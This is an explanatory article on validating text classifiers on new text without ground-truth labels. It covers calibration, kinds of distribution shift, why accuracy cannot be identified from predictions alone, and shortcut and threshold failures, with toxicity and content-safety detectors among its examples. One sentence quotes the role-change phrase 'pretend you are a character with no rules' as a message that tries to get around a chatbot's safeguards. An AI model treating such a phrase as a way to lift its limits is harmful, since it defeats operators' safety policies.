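# Validating a text classifier on new kinds of text without ground-truth labels

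## What does it mean to validate a text classifier, and what changes when the text comes from elsewhere?

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might mark product reviews as complaints, identify parliamentary speeches about health policy, or flag toxic messages to a chatbot. Online platforms use classifiers to filter posts, and social scientists use them to measure the content of collections too large to read. Validating a classifier means comparing its answers with ground truth, which is a set of labels that people accept as correct, usually because trained readers assigned them under written rules. Developers normally do this within the source domain, the kind of text on which they trained the classifier. People then use many classifiers on an external corpus, a new body of text without ground-truth labels, which technical papers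 tend to call the "target".

### From a document to a class

Many current classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The developer takes a model that has already learned the general patterns of text, often a fairly small one such as BERT, adds a final layer with one output per class, and trains the whole model on labelled examples. For each new document, the final layer produces a raw score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, such as 0.85 for "complaint" and 0.15 for "no complaint". The classifier normally chooses the most probable class, though an operator can set a stricter probability threshold for flagging a document.

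A prompted language model instead receives an instruction that describes the classes, followed by the document, and writes the name of a class as ordinary text. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that nothing maps this output directly to class probabilities. To get a confidence score, one can ask the model to state how confident it is, run the same prompt several times and count how often each class comes up, or read off the probability that the model gave to the word (strictly, the token) naming the class. Some providers do not expose token probabilities.

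These substitutes can be coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues prompted the open model Qwen3-32B to state its confidence on SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences, it gave only eight distinct values, and more than half of its responses were exactly 95 per cent. For the repeated-prompt method, they drew four answers per document, so with two classes the winning class can score only 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

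### The held-out test and its measures

Before training, developers set aside a random sample of their labelled documents and keep it from the model. After training, they run the classifier on this held-out test set and cross-tabulate its answers with the ground truth to get a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 1,000 product reviews, of which 200 are complaints.

| | Classifier: complaint | Classifier: no complaint | Total |
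|---|---|---|---|
| Truly a complaint | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly no complaint | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (160 + 760) / 1,000, or 92 per cent. Recall is the share of true complaints that the classifier finds, 160 of 200, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-complaints that it wrongly marks as complaints, 40 of 800, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of the reviews it marks that really are complaints, 160 of 200, or 80 per cent. Prevalence is the true share of complaints in the collection, and the predicted share is the share that the classifier marks, rightly or wrongly. Both are 20 per cent here, but only because the number of missed complaints happens to equal the number of false positives, 40 each.

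Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare, and Google's machine learning course material advises against it for unbalanced data. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) give an extreme example in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. The rule "war never occurs", applied to every pair of countries in every year, is right more than 99 per cent of the time but has zero recall for wars.

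A held-out score carries over to new text only if that text comes from the same source in the same way. The test documents are a random sample from a population of texts, and the score estimates how the classifier would do on the rest of that population. For a sentiment classifier tested on IMDB film reviews, the population is IMDB film reviews. In *Generalization of NLP Models*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) compare this to clinical trials, where researchers must say which patients a result is meant to cover. They note that many standard language benchmarks have no clearly defined population.

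Their hypothetical example shows how a good score can mislead. Researchers collect 500 customer emails from each of two companies. Company A gives better service, and its emails carry the signature "from org-A". A neural network that uses the signature to predict satisfaction gets over 90 per cent right, while a simpler model that relies on words such as "great" and "mediocre" gets 75 per cent. The held-out emails carry the same signature, so testing on them cannot reveal the shortcut, but testing on emails from a third company would.

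### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the class it picks. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 90 per cent of the answers it gives at 90 per cent confidence are right. Moreo (2025) explains in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that when such a classifier returns 0.95 for a class, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the decision is wrong.

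A classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular body of text. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) call a classifier calibrated on a sample if, among the documents with score α, a fraction α truly belong to the class. They add that a classifier cannot in general meet this condition on two samples whose class mixes differ. In the review example, suppose the classifier is calibrated on a collection where 20 per cent of reviews are complaints, and it gives one review a score of 0.7. If complaints fall to 2 per cent, while complaints and non-complaints each read as before, the same review still scores 0.7, but by Bayes' rule the chance that it is a complaint is only 16 per cent.

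Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, observe that neural networks calibrated on source data are rarely calibrated on a new domain. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work on a model that searched biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). Its precision on the test set was 62.5 per cent, but when experts checked 30 of its high-confidence findings in new abstracts, six were correct.

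With prompted models, "confidence" can refer to either the token probabilities or the confidence the model states. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. In the small models tested in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same items. Studies disagree on which signal is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes at least some of this disagreement to how the two are compared, since the ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers are identical.

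### Three ways in which new text can differ

Distribution shift means any difference between the source domain and the external corpus. Researchers sort shifts by what stays fixed. Here *x* is a text, *y* is its correct label, *p*(*y*) is the mix of classes, and *p*(*x*) is the mix of texts.

In label shift, the proportion of texts in each class, *p*(*y*), changes, but the distribution of texts within each class, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same. For example, if an electronics shop sells a faulty batch of headphones, complaints become more common, but each one reads much like those of the month before. Class proportions can vary a good deal. In the Amazon reviews that González and colleagues used, one-star ratings made up 9.3 per cent for books and 19.3 per cent for electronics. Going from books to electronics would not be pure label shift, however, because the complaints themselves would also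 change, from plots to batteries, for instance.

Even pure label shift alters most of the measures above. Suppose the invented classifier is run on 1,000 reviews with only 20 complaints, and its recall stays at 80 per cent and its false positive rate at 5 per cent. It finds 16 complaints and raises 49 false alarms. Precision drops from 80 to about 25 per cent, and the predicted share of complaints is 6.5 per cent, against a true share of 2 per cent. But accuracy rises from 92 to 94.7 per cent.

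In covariate shift, the mix of texts, *p*(*x*), changes, but the probability of each label for a given text, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a classifier for speeches on health policy might be trained on long budget debates and then run on the short exchanges of question time. A reader following the same rules would label a given passage the same way in both settings, but the classifier can still fail. González and colleagues note that a model may have fitted poorly the kinds of text that were scarce in training, and these errors start to matter once such text becomes common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) sets up a test of this sort for document classifiers, using the same document types from different and mostly later sources. Many of the new documents began as digital files, whereas almost none in the original collection did.

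Concept shift means that the same text should get a different label in the new setting, so *p*(*y*|*x*) itself changes. On a public forum, "pretend you are a character with no rules" is an invitation to a game, but when someone types it into a chatbot, the operator's policy may count it as an attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A classifier that applies the forum's rule perfectly would still mislabel such messages, because the correct rule has changed.

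Real corpora often combine these shifts, and it can be hard to tell which one hurt performance. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a model that marks personal information in documents. Its F1, a score combining precision and recall, was 86.4 per cent on familiar sources and 42.5 per cent on new judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The developers mainly suspected mismatched label definitions, followed by the type of document and a shortage of training data, but they did not test these explanations separately.

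Accuracy doesn't always drop sharply on new kinds of text. *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* (2025) tests a classifier of online comments. Its macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) was about 0.84 on the kind of comments it was trained on, 0.86 on comments about medicine and 0.82 on programming. It did noticeably worse on language and music, partly because some classes were very rare there. The size of the drop also depends on the training text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) examines a detector of AI-written Chinese text. When trained on news, it stayed between 86 and 89 per cent accurate on other kinds of writing, but when trained on questions and answers, it fell to 61.8 per cent on legal text. These figures may overstate how well the detector would do without labels, because the evaluators used labelled samples from each new domain to choose the cut-off. *Political Leaning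 and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers with over 90 per cent accuracy on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users reached barely 65 per cent on tweets by ordinary users.

### Nearly everything in one class

Suppose a classifier with a good held-out score runs on an external corpus and puts nearly every document in a single class, with high confidence. This one-class output may be correct, since the corpus may consist almost entirely of that class. It may also be the result of a systematic generalisation failure, in which the classifier's learned rule does not carry over to the new text and its errors favour one class. The output can look the same in both cases, and Garg and colleagues proved that accuracy on unlabelled text cannot be determined without assumptions about the shift.

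A detector may flag very little text both because most of the text is harmless and because it misses most of what is harmful. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested existing toxicity detectors, most of them built around social media, on some 10,000 messages that people had typed into the open chatbot Vicuna. About 7.1 per cent of the messages were toxic. Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, found 2.7 per cent of the toxic ones at its recommended threshold, with a precision of 90.9 per cent. At that prevalence, it would flag about two messages in a thousand. A researcher who looked only at its output would see an almost wholly harmless corpus and would not know that the detector had missed about 97 per cent of the toxic messages.

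HateBERT, a model for abusive language, does much the same task but gave nearly opposite results on the same messages, with a recall of 77.3 per cent and a precision of 6.3 per cent. If the 7.1 per cent toxicity rate held in the messages scored, HateBERT marked almost nine in ten of them as toxic.

### Counting and deciding

How much a failure matters depends on how the output is used. Some users want to know what share of a corpus belongs to a class. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which introduces a shared evaluation of methods for estimating such shares, gives tweet sentiment as a typical case because few analysts care about any single tweet. Other users have to make decisions about single documents, such as which post to remove.

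A count of the classifier's positive answers can be accurate despite many individual mistakes, provided that they cancel, as the 40 misses and 40 false alarms do in the confusion matrix. But *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that, for fixed error rates, this count is unbiased at only one true prevalence. With a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, that prevalence is 20 per cent, the same as in the invented test set.

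Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still give badly biased estimates of each class's share. Sometimes the bias is deliberate. Jerzak and colleagues point to spam filters, whose designers let some spam through because people mind losing a real email more than seeing spam. The spam folder is therefore a biased measure of how much spam arrives, even when the filter works as intended.

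When a classifier is used to make decisions about individual posts, wrongly removing one does not make up for wrongly leaving another in place, so the user needs to know precision and recall, and which kind of mistake does more harm. About nine in ten of the chatbot messages that Perspective API marked as toxic were toxic, which could be acceptable to an operator who wants to block messages automatically and rarely block one wrongly. But its count of toxic messages is useless, because it was roughly a thirtieth of the true number. Its figure for the share of harmless messages would be 99.8 per cent instead of 92.9, and whether that seven-point error matters depends on the purpose.

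## Why can the predictions alone not say which explanation is right?

A predicted share depends on both how common the class is and how the classifier errs, and many combinations of the two give the same number. ToxicChat could show what Perspective API had missed only because people had labelled the messages.

### One known number and three unknown ones

The documents that a classifier puts in a class come from two groups. Some truly belong there, and their share of the whole corpus is recall times prevalence. The rest are false positives, and their share is the false positive rate times the share of documents outside the class. Adding the two gives

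predicted share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the invented product reviews of the first section, this is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 20 per cent.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the equation has three unknowns (prevalence and the two error rates), but the data supply only one piece of information, the share of positive results.

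Lewis and Torgerson stress that the accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on the population. A test may be close to perfect in one group of animals and much worse in another, for instance because the second group carries other infections, so they advise considerable caution with manufacturers' accuracy figures. A classifier's recall and false positive rate on held-out texts from the source domain are similar figures, so using them to fill the gap calls for the same caution.

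### Three readings of the same 400 posts

Suppose a classifier labels forum posts as hostile or harmless. On a source test set with equal numbers of each, its recall for hostile posts is 0.90 and its false positive rate is 0.02, so its accuracy is 94 per cent. A researcher then runs it on 10,000 posts from another forum, and it labels 400 as hostile. Three situations would each produce this result.

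| | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.3% | 25% | 50% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Truly hostile posts | 227 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Hostile posts marked | 205 | 250 | 300 |
| Harmless posts marked | 195 | 150 | 100 |
| **All posts marked** | **400** | **400** | **400** |
| Hostile posts missed | 22 | 2,250 | 4,700 |
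| Accuracy | 97.8% | 76% | 52% |

In Reading A, the new forum is friendly and the classifier works as well as it did before, while in Reading C, half of the posts are hostile and the classifier misses 94 per cent of them. Yet precision is higher in Reading C (75 per cent) than in Reading A (51 per cent), because hostile posts are so common in C. A researcher who read only the marked posts would therefore rate the classifier most highly in Reading C, even though it performs worst there.

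These are three cases from a continuous range. If the false positive rate stays at 0.02, any prevalence from about 2 to 100 per cent fits the 400 marked posts, as long as recall takes the matching value. If the false positive rate can also change, the forum may contain no hostile posts, because a rate of 0.04 would by itself produce 400 false positives.

Running the classifier on more posts doesn't help show which reading is right. If the 10,000 posts are a random sample from a larger forum, the margin of error on the predicted share is about 0.4 percentage points, and with a million posts it would be about 0.04. But all three readings imply the same 4 per cent, so a more precise result is still equally probable under each and doesn't change the odds between them. A Bayesian model will still return an estimate if the researcher supplies prior beliefs about the unknowns. However, according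 to *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, with a single test those beliefs must be informative and the estimates will be sensitive to them.

### Does the text itself settle the matter?

Besides the count, a researcher has the 10,000 posts themselves, the classifier's confidence in each answer, and the labelled source data. Garg and colleagues show that even all of this is not enough, in general, to tell which explanation is right.

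They assume the researcher knows exactly how often each text occurs with each label in the source domain, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*), and how often each text occurs in the external corpus, *p*ₜ(*x*). The confidence scores add no information, since the classifier computes them from the texts. The researcher still doesn't know *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label for a given text in the external corpus. Accuracy is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. According to their Proposition 1, without further assumptions about the classifier, accuracy on the external corpus is identifiable if and only if *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*) and *p*ₜ(*x*), together with any assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*).

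For the "if" half of the proof, suppose only one labelling rule is possible. A researcher can then apply it to the external texts and work out how often the classifier is wrong. For the "only if" half, suppose that two rules fit everything the researcher knows but disagree about some texts. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that labels a disputed text "hostile" where the second rule makes hostility more probable than the first does, and "harmless" where the second rule makes it less probable. This classifier has a higher error under the first rule than under the second. Since the available data are identical in both cases, no calculation on them can return the right error in both.

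In the forum example, changing the true label of 45 marked posts and 2,228 unmarked ones from harmless to hostile turns Reading A into Reading B. The wording and score of every post stay the same. The relabelled posts might be veiled insults of a kind that never occurred in the source domain, or remarks that count as hostile under the new forum's rules but did not under the old forum's. In either case, the source labels contain no information about them.

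Two labelling rules can disagree and still give a classifier the same accuracy, if their differences happen to balance, so the proof does not imply that every classifier's accuracy is in doubt after every shift. But a researcher without labels would need some reason to believe that the differences balance.

### The same data under label shift and covariate shift

This uncertainty remains even if we consider only well-behaved kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues show this with a small example that needs only label shift and covariate shift. They conclude in Corollary 1 that, without assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

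They reduce each text to a single number *x*. In the source domain, the numbers for each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) of the same width, with different centres. The external corpus is a mixture of the same two curves in different proportions. There are two ways to read this. Under label shift, each curve still belongs to its class. Under covariate shift, each value of *x* keeps its old probability of each label. Either way, one can estimate the classifier's error on the external corpus by reweighting the mistakes it made on the source data, but the weights differ:

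- under label shift, each mistake counts *p*ₜ(*y*)/*p*ₛ(*y*) times, according to how much more or less common its true class has become;
- under covariate shift, it counts *p*ₜ(*x*)/*p*ₛ(*x*) times, according to how much more or less common its text has become.

Suppose the lower curve, for harmless posts, centres on 0 and the upper curve, for hostile posts, centres on about 3.3. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier marks everything above 2.05. On a balanced source test, this gives a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, as before. If 97.7 per cent of posts on the new forum come from the lower curve and 2.3 per cent from the upper one, the classifier marks 4 per cent of them.

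Two sets of figures follow correctly from the same data, depending on which kind of shift is assumed. Under label shift, the result is Reading A, with 2.3 per cent hostile posts and 97.8 per cent accuracy. In the balanced source domain, a post halfway between the two centres had an even chance of being hostile. Label shift lowers that chance to 2.3 per cent because hostile posts are now much rarer, but under covariate shift it is still 50 per cent. Many of the borderline posts from the lower curve therefore count as hostile under covariate shift, which gives a prevalence of about 9 per cent, recall of about 42 per cent and accuracy of about 94.5 per cent.

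The two errors can be equal, such as when the source domain is balanced and the classifier's cut-off lies exactly midway between the two centres. Garg and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they state that the errors differ for every classifier. But in general, a method that is right under one kind of shift will be wrong under the other, and the data do not show which kind has occurred.

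Later work reaches similar conclusions. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), without assumptions about the shift one cannot meaningfully predict either the labels in the new data or their distribution, so the problem affects prevalence as well as accuracy. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, consider classifiers that may return several labels when they are unsure. Always answering "hostile or harmless" would be safe but useless. They prove that two versions of an external corpus can look identical without labels and yet need different cut-offs. A label-free method that is reliable for every class in both versions must therefore return needlessly many labels in one of them, however much unlabelled text is available.

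### What assumptions make possible

These results do not rule out estimates that rest on a stated assumption. Han and colleagues point out that assuming label shift, covariate shift or some other link between the two domains narrows the set of situations that fit the data, sometimes to one. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence, and they acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts.

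Under covariate shift, for instance, accuracy is identifiable if every kind of text in the external corpus also occurs in the source domain, because the source labels then show how to label each kind. Under label shift with known error rates, the equation above can be solved for prevalence. Each estimate is only as good as its assumption, which has to come from knowledge of how the texts and labels arose.

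A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single value. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies this approach to early COVID-19 data, using bounds on the accuracy of the tests and on who got tested. For the forum, suppose the researcher assumes that the false positive rate lies between 0.01 and 0.03, and recall between 0.50 and 0.95. Prevalence must then lie between 1.1 and 6.1 per cent, which may be precise enough to be useful. But if recall could be as low as 0.06, the upper limit rises to 60 per cent. The width of the range therefore depends mostly on whether the researcher can rule out a collapse in recall, which is the point in dispute.

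The predictions can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. If the classifier had marked only 50 of the 10,000 posts, a false positive rate of 0.02 would be very unlikely to still hold, since harmless posts alone should have produced close to 200 false alarms. Lewis and Torgerson make a similar point about medical tests. If the assumed error rates imply a negative prevalence, they must be wrong for that population. The 400 marked posts pass this check, but they would also pass it in Readings B and C if recall had collapsed, so passing is weak evidence that the old error rates still hold.

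### A correct share from an unreliable classifier

Researchers often judge a predicted share by whether it looks plausible or matches an earlier estimate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports a case in which the share was exactly right but the classifier was poor. Kotte prompted three small open language models to label tweets from TweetEval, a benchmark with human labels. In a sample of 500 tweets, 43.0 per cent had human labels of hate speech, and one of the models, Zephyr, labelled the same percentage as hate speech. But Zephyr missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 per cent of the benign ones.

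In numbers of tweets, that means 68 misses among 215 hateful tweets and 68 false alarms among 285 benign ones. The errors cancel in the total, although more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a system for tracking harmful content on a platform, gives the general formula. Rearranged, it reads

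predicted share − prevalence = false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) − (1 − recall) × prevalence

The right-hand side is the share of false alarms minus the share of misses. With Zephyr's error rates, the two shares are equal only when about 43 per cent of the texts are hate speech. If Zephyr had the same error rates on a corpus with 5 per cent hate speech, it would label about 26 per cent of the texts as hate speech.

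A better classifier can even give a worse estimate of the share of hateful tweets. When Kotte let Zephyr reason briefly before answering, it missed fewer of the hateful tweets (20.2 per cent), and the published figures imply that its false alarm rate also fell slightly. But its estimate of the share rose to 47.0 per cent, further from the true value. Someone who chose the prompt whose estimate was closer to the true share would have picked the worse one.

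Plausible shares can also be badly wrong. Mistral and Qwen each classed 43.9 per cent of tweets about abortion as opposed to abortion, which few people would find surprising, but human annotators classed 67.5 per cent that way. All three models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so these error rates may not hold for larger models, but errors can cancel out in the overall shares whatever the model's size.

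### Why running it again adds nothing

A fine-tuned classifier normally applies the same fixed calculation every time, so a second run on the forum posts would mark the same 400 whether Reading A, B or C is correct. Repeating the run can reveal a software fault or a mix-up of files, but it provides no evidence about whether the marks are right.

Prompted language models can give different answers from run to run because they usually pick each word partly at random. The "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed for consistent labels, but notes that small differences may remain, for example because of how servers schedule the work. These settings make a study's results easier to reproduce, including its mistakes. Kotte used a temperature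 of 0, so running Zephyr again would have returned essentially the same 136 wrong labels.

At a higher temperature, repeated runs show how much of the output is due to chance. A majority vote can remove some of those random errors, but not an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and tests for them by sampling 15 more answers to a question that the model got wrong. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the original wrong answer.

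*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gives a clear example from a different kind of task. Riasat gave three language models a table of gene statistics and asked each of them ten times to pick the top 20 genes from a group with borderline significance. A standard statistical procedure determined the correct list. Each model returned the same genes in all ten runs, so nobody could have told the three apart by stability alone. But Gemini's list matched the correct one completely, ChatGPT's had an overlap of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's had none.

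Changing the input slightly is a more demanding test than repeating it. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) reworded, translated and otherwise altered questions from finance exams and financial reports, then compared the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the correct ones. When a model's answers varied a good deal between versions of a question, about a third were wrong, compared with about 6 per cent when they were highly consistent. But most answers were consistent, so that group still contained 60 per cent of all the wrong answers. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model had given the same wrong answer to every version.

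So an unstable label is a good reason to recheck a document, but a label may be wrong even if it is stable. This matters particularly for one-class output, where the suspected fault is a learned rule that no longer fits. If the forum classifier has learned to recognise hostility by swear words, it will miss a politely worded threat on every run.

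## How does a classifier come to give one confident answer to nearly everything?

A classifier can assign nearly every text to one class for several reasons, and more than one may apply in the same corpus. Each affects the scores differently, though some of the differences are visible only in labelled text.

### Cues that work only in the source domain

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes most easily. If the developer gathered the classes from different places, the easiest cue may be a trace of where each text came from, like the signature "from org-A" in the invented customer emails. Researchers call such cues shortcuts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) gives a detailed real example. It audits ISOT, a popular corpus of genuine and fake news on which classifiers routinely score above 98 per cent.

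ISOT contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article has a subject field, and no subject occurs in both classes. A model that read only this field reached an F1 of 1.000. The text also identifies the source, since the name Reuters appears in 99.2 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and all exact duplicates, but a simple classifier based on word counts still reached an F1 of 0.981. Without the 1,000 words it weighted most heavily, it still reached 0.926. Those words included some that have little to do with whether a story is true, such as "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of newswire copy, and "video" and "getty", which come from web pages with embedded media and picture credits.

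Verma then split the corpus by subject. The training articles were genuine political news and fake articles on three subjects, and the test articles were genuine world news and fake articles on three other subjects. Of the 11,024 test articles, 11.9 per cent were fake. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the training articles. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects but 0.259 on the new subjects, where its recall was 0.999 and its precision 0.149.

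Dividing the correctly marked share of the corpus (recall times prevalence) by precision gives the share of articles that it marked as fake:

predicted share = recall × prevalence / precision = 0.9992 × 0.119 / 0.1489 ≈ 0.80

DistilBERT therefore marked about 80 per cent of the articles as fake, although only 11.9 per cent were fake. Its false positive rate was 77 per cent, up from about 0.03 per cent on an ordinary random test split. For comparison, marking every article as fake would have given an F1 of 0.213.

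The failure persisted when Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which change the starting point of training. F1 averaged 0.9999 on the held-out articles but 0.258 on the new subjects. A much simpler linear classifier, trained on the same articles, scored slightly lower than DistilBERT on the held-out articles (0.991 against 0.999) but far higher on the new subjects, with an F1 of 0.807. It marked about 16 per cent of the articles as fake. Anyone choosing between the two by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worse on the new subjects. Testing on later articles from the same publishers would not have revealed the problem either, because DistilBERT scored 0.992 there.

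Verma attributes this to DistilBERT learning the publishers' style more sharply than the linear model did, but that can only be part of the explanation. Reuters wrote the genuine articles in both the training and test sets, so a model that relied only on Reuters style should have recognised the genuine world news too. DistilBERT must also have used something that differs between political and world coverage, which the audit does not identify.

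Verma also trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake text gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. All the models were less accurate than labelling every statement genuine. Some of this failure may be due to length, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415. A classifier that can barely tell the classes apart may still produce an unremarkable mix of answers. DistilBERT's published error rates imply that it marked about 58 per cent of the statements as fake, when the true share was 43.6 per cent.

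### A good ranking with the cut-off in the wrong place

If a classifier's scores all shift up or down on new text, nearly every document can fall on the same side of the cut-off even when the scores still rank the documents well. This explains much of DistilBERT's failure on the new ISOT subjects, where its AUC was still 0.965.

Verma uses three further measures to separate a poor cut-off from a poor ranking. Prior-matched F1 is the F1 score after randomly dropping genuine articles until fake ones make up 46.1 per cent, as in the ordinary test. Best-threshold F1 is the highest F1 any cut-off could achieve. Average precision summarises precision over all cut-offs, so it does not depend on the one in use.

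| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, new subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Prior-matched F1, new subjects | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| Best-threshold F1, new subjects | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| Average precision, ordinary test | 0.9995 | 1.000 |
| Average precision, new subjects | 0.948 | 0.871 |
| AUC, new subjects | 0.987 | 0.965 |

For the linear model, restoring the old class mix (prior matching) recovers most of the lost F1. DistilBERT's F1 rises from 0.259 to 0.689, but labelling every article as fake would score 0.631 at that mix, and the model still marks 77 per cent of genuine articles as fake. Moving the cut-off reduces that share and raises F1 to 0.802 on the original mix, but finding the best cut-off requires labels from the new subjects.

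Label shift alone could not have caused this, because it would not have changed the false positive rate. The models also lost some ranking ability. Verma measures this loss by the fall in average precision, which was 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT. These figures may overstate the loss, because average precision also tends to fall when the positive class becomes rarer, although Verma treats it as unaffected by the class mix. AUC, which does not depend on the class mix, fell by about 1.2 points for the linear model and 3.5 for DistilBERT.

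Scores can also drift the other way. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish content-safety classifier at the company Billennium and describe it in *Baszta*. They ran an early version on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 requests, 505 of which (97 per cent) count as "crime". The average crime probability for texts in this class was 0.83 on the developers' own validation data but only 0.19 on the benchmark. At most 38 per cent of the benchmark's crime requests can therefore have scored 0.5 or more, so the classifier would have missed most of them at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

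Górski and colleagues diagnose poor calibration and consider the ranking largely intact. This diagnosis fits sexual content (AUC 0.93) and self-harm (AUC 0.94) better than crime (AUC 0.72), though the crime figure is uncertain because only 15 requests in the benchmark were not about crime. The style of the text also changed, from mostly statements in the training data to instructions such as "write how to" in the benchmark.

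Choosing a new cut-off on the benchmark produced the opposite one-class output. For a later version of the classifier, this method gave a crime cut-off of 0.025, and the classifier then flagged crime in every safe text. The benchmark contains no safe text, so these errors did not lower the benchmark score. A rule that marks every request as crime and does nothing else gets a micro-F1 (F1 over all label decisions pooled together) of 0.910 on the benchmark, not far below the tuned classifier's 0.929. When the developers instead chose the cut-offs on data that included safe text, the classifier flagged 5.5 per cent of safe texts, but its macro-F1 on the benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

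### Falling back on the training mix

Sometimes a network can extract little useful information from a text. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without the input.

The last layer of a classifier computes

scores = *W* φ(*x*) + *b*

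where φ(*x*) stands for the features that the earlier layers extracted from text *x*, *W* for the learned weights, and *b* for constants that do not depend on the text. Kang and colleagues took image networks apart and found that the features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions to which the weights respond. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer, and the constants come to dominate the output.

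What the constants amount to depends on the training objective. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a share π of the training documents is hostile and the network must give every document the same probability *q* of being hostile. Its average penalty is

−π log *q* − (1 − π) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* = π. The best constant guess is thus the class mix of the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless posts should drift towards 50 per cent confidence, and one trained on 90 per cent harmless posts towards "harmless" at 90 per cent.

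A classifier trained on unbalanced classes can therefore put nearly every document in one class with high confidence just by falling back on the constant. After balanced training, falling back on the constant might still put nearly all documents in one class if the constants lean slightly to one side, but the confidences would cluster just above 50 per cent. It therefore cannot fully explain a balanced classifier that labels nearly everything "harmless" at 99 per cent.

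The ISOT audit is less clear. Its article counts imply that about 60 per cent of the training articles in the subject test were fake, so a fallback would have pushed DistilBERT towards "fake", but with only about 60 per cent confidence. F1 and AUC do not show the model's confidence, so they cannot rule out a fallback as a contributing cause.

There is little evidence for text. Only one of the eight datasets Kang and colleagues used is text, a set of Amazon reviews they classified with DistilBERT. To make the shift larger, they kept only the reviews by new users that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so the outputs for these reviews might have been closer to the constant even without any drift.

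### High confidence on unfamiliar text

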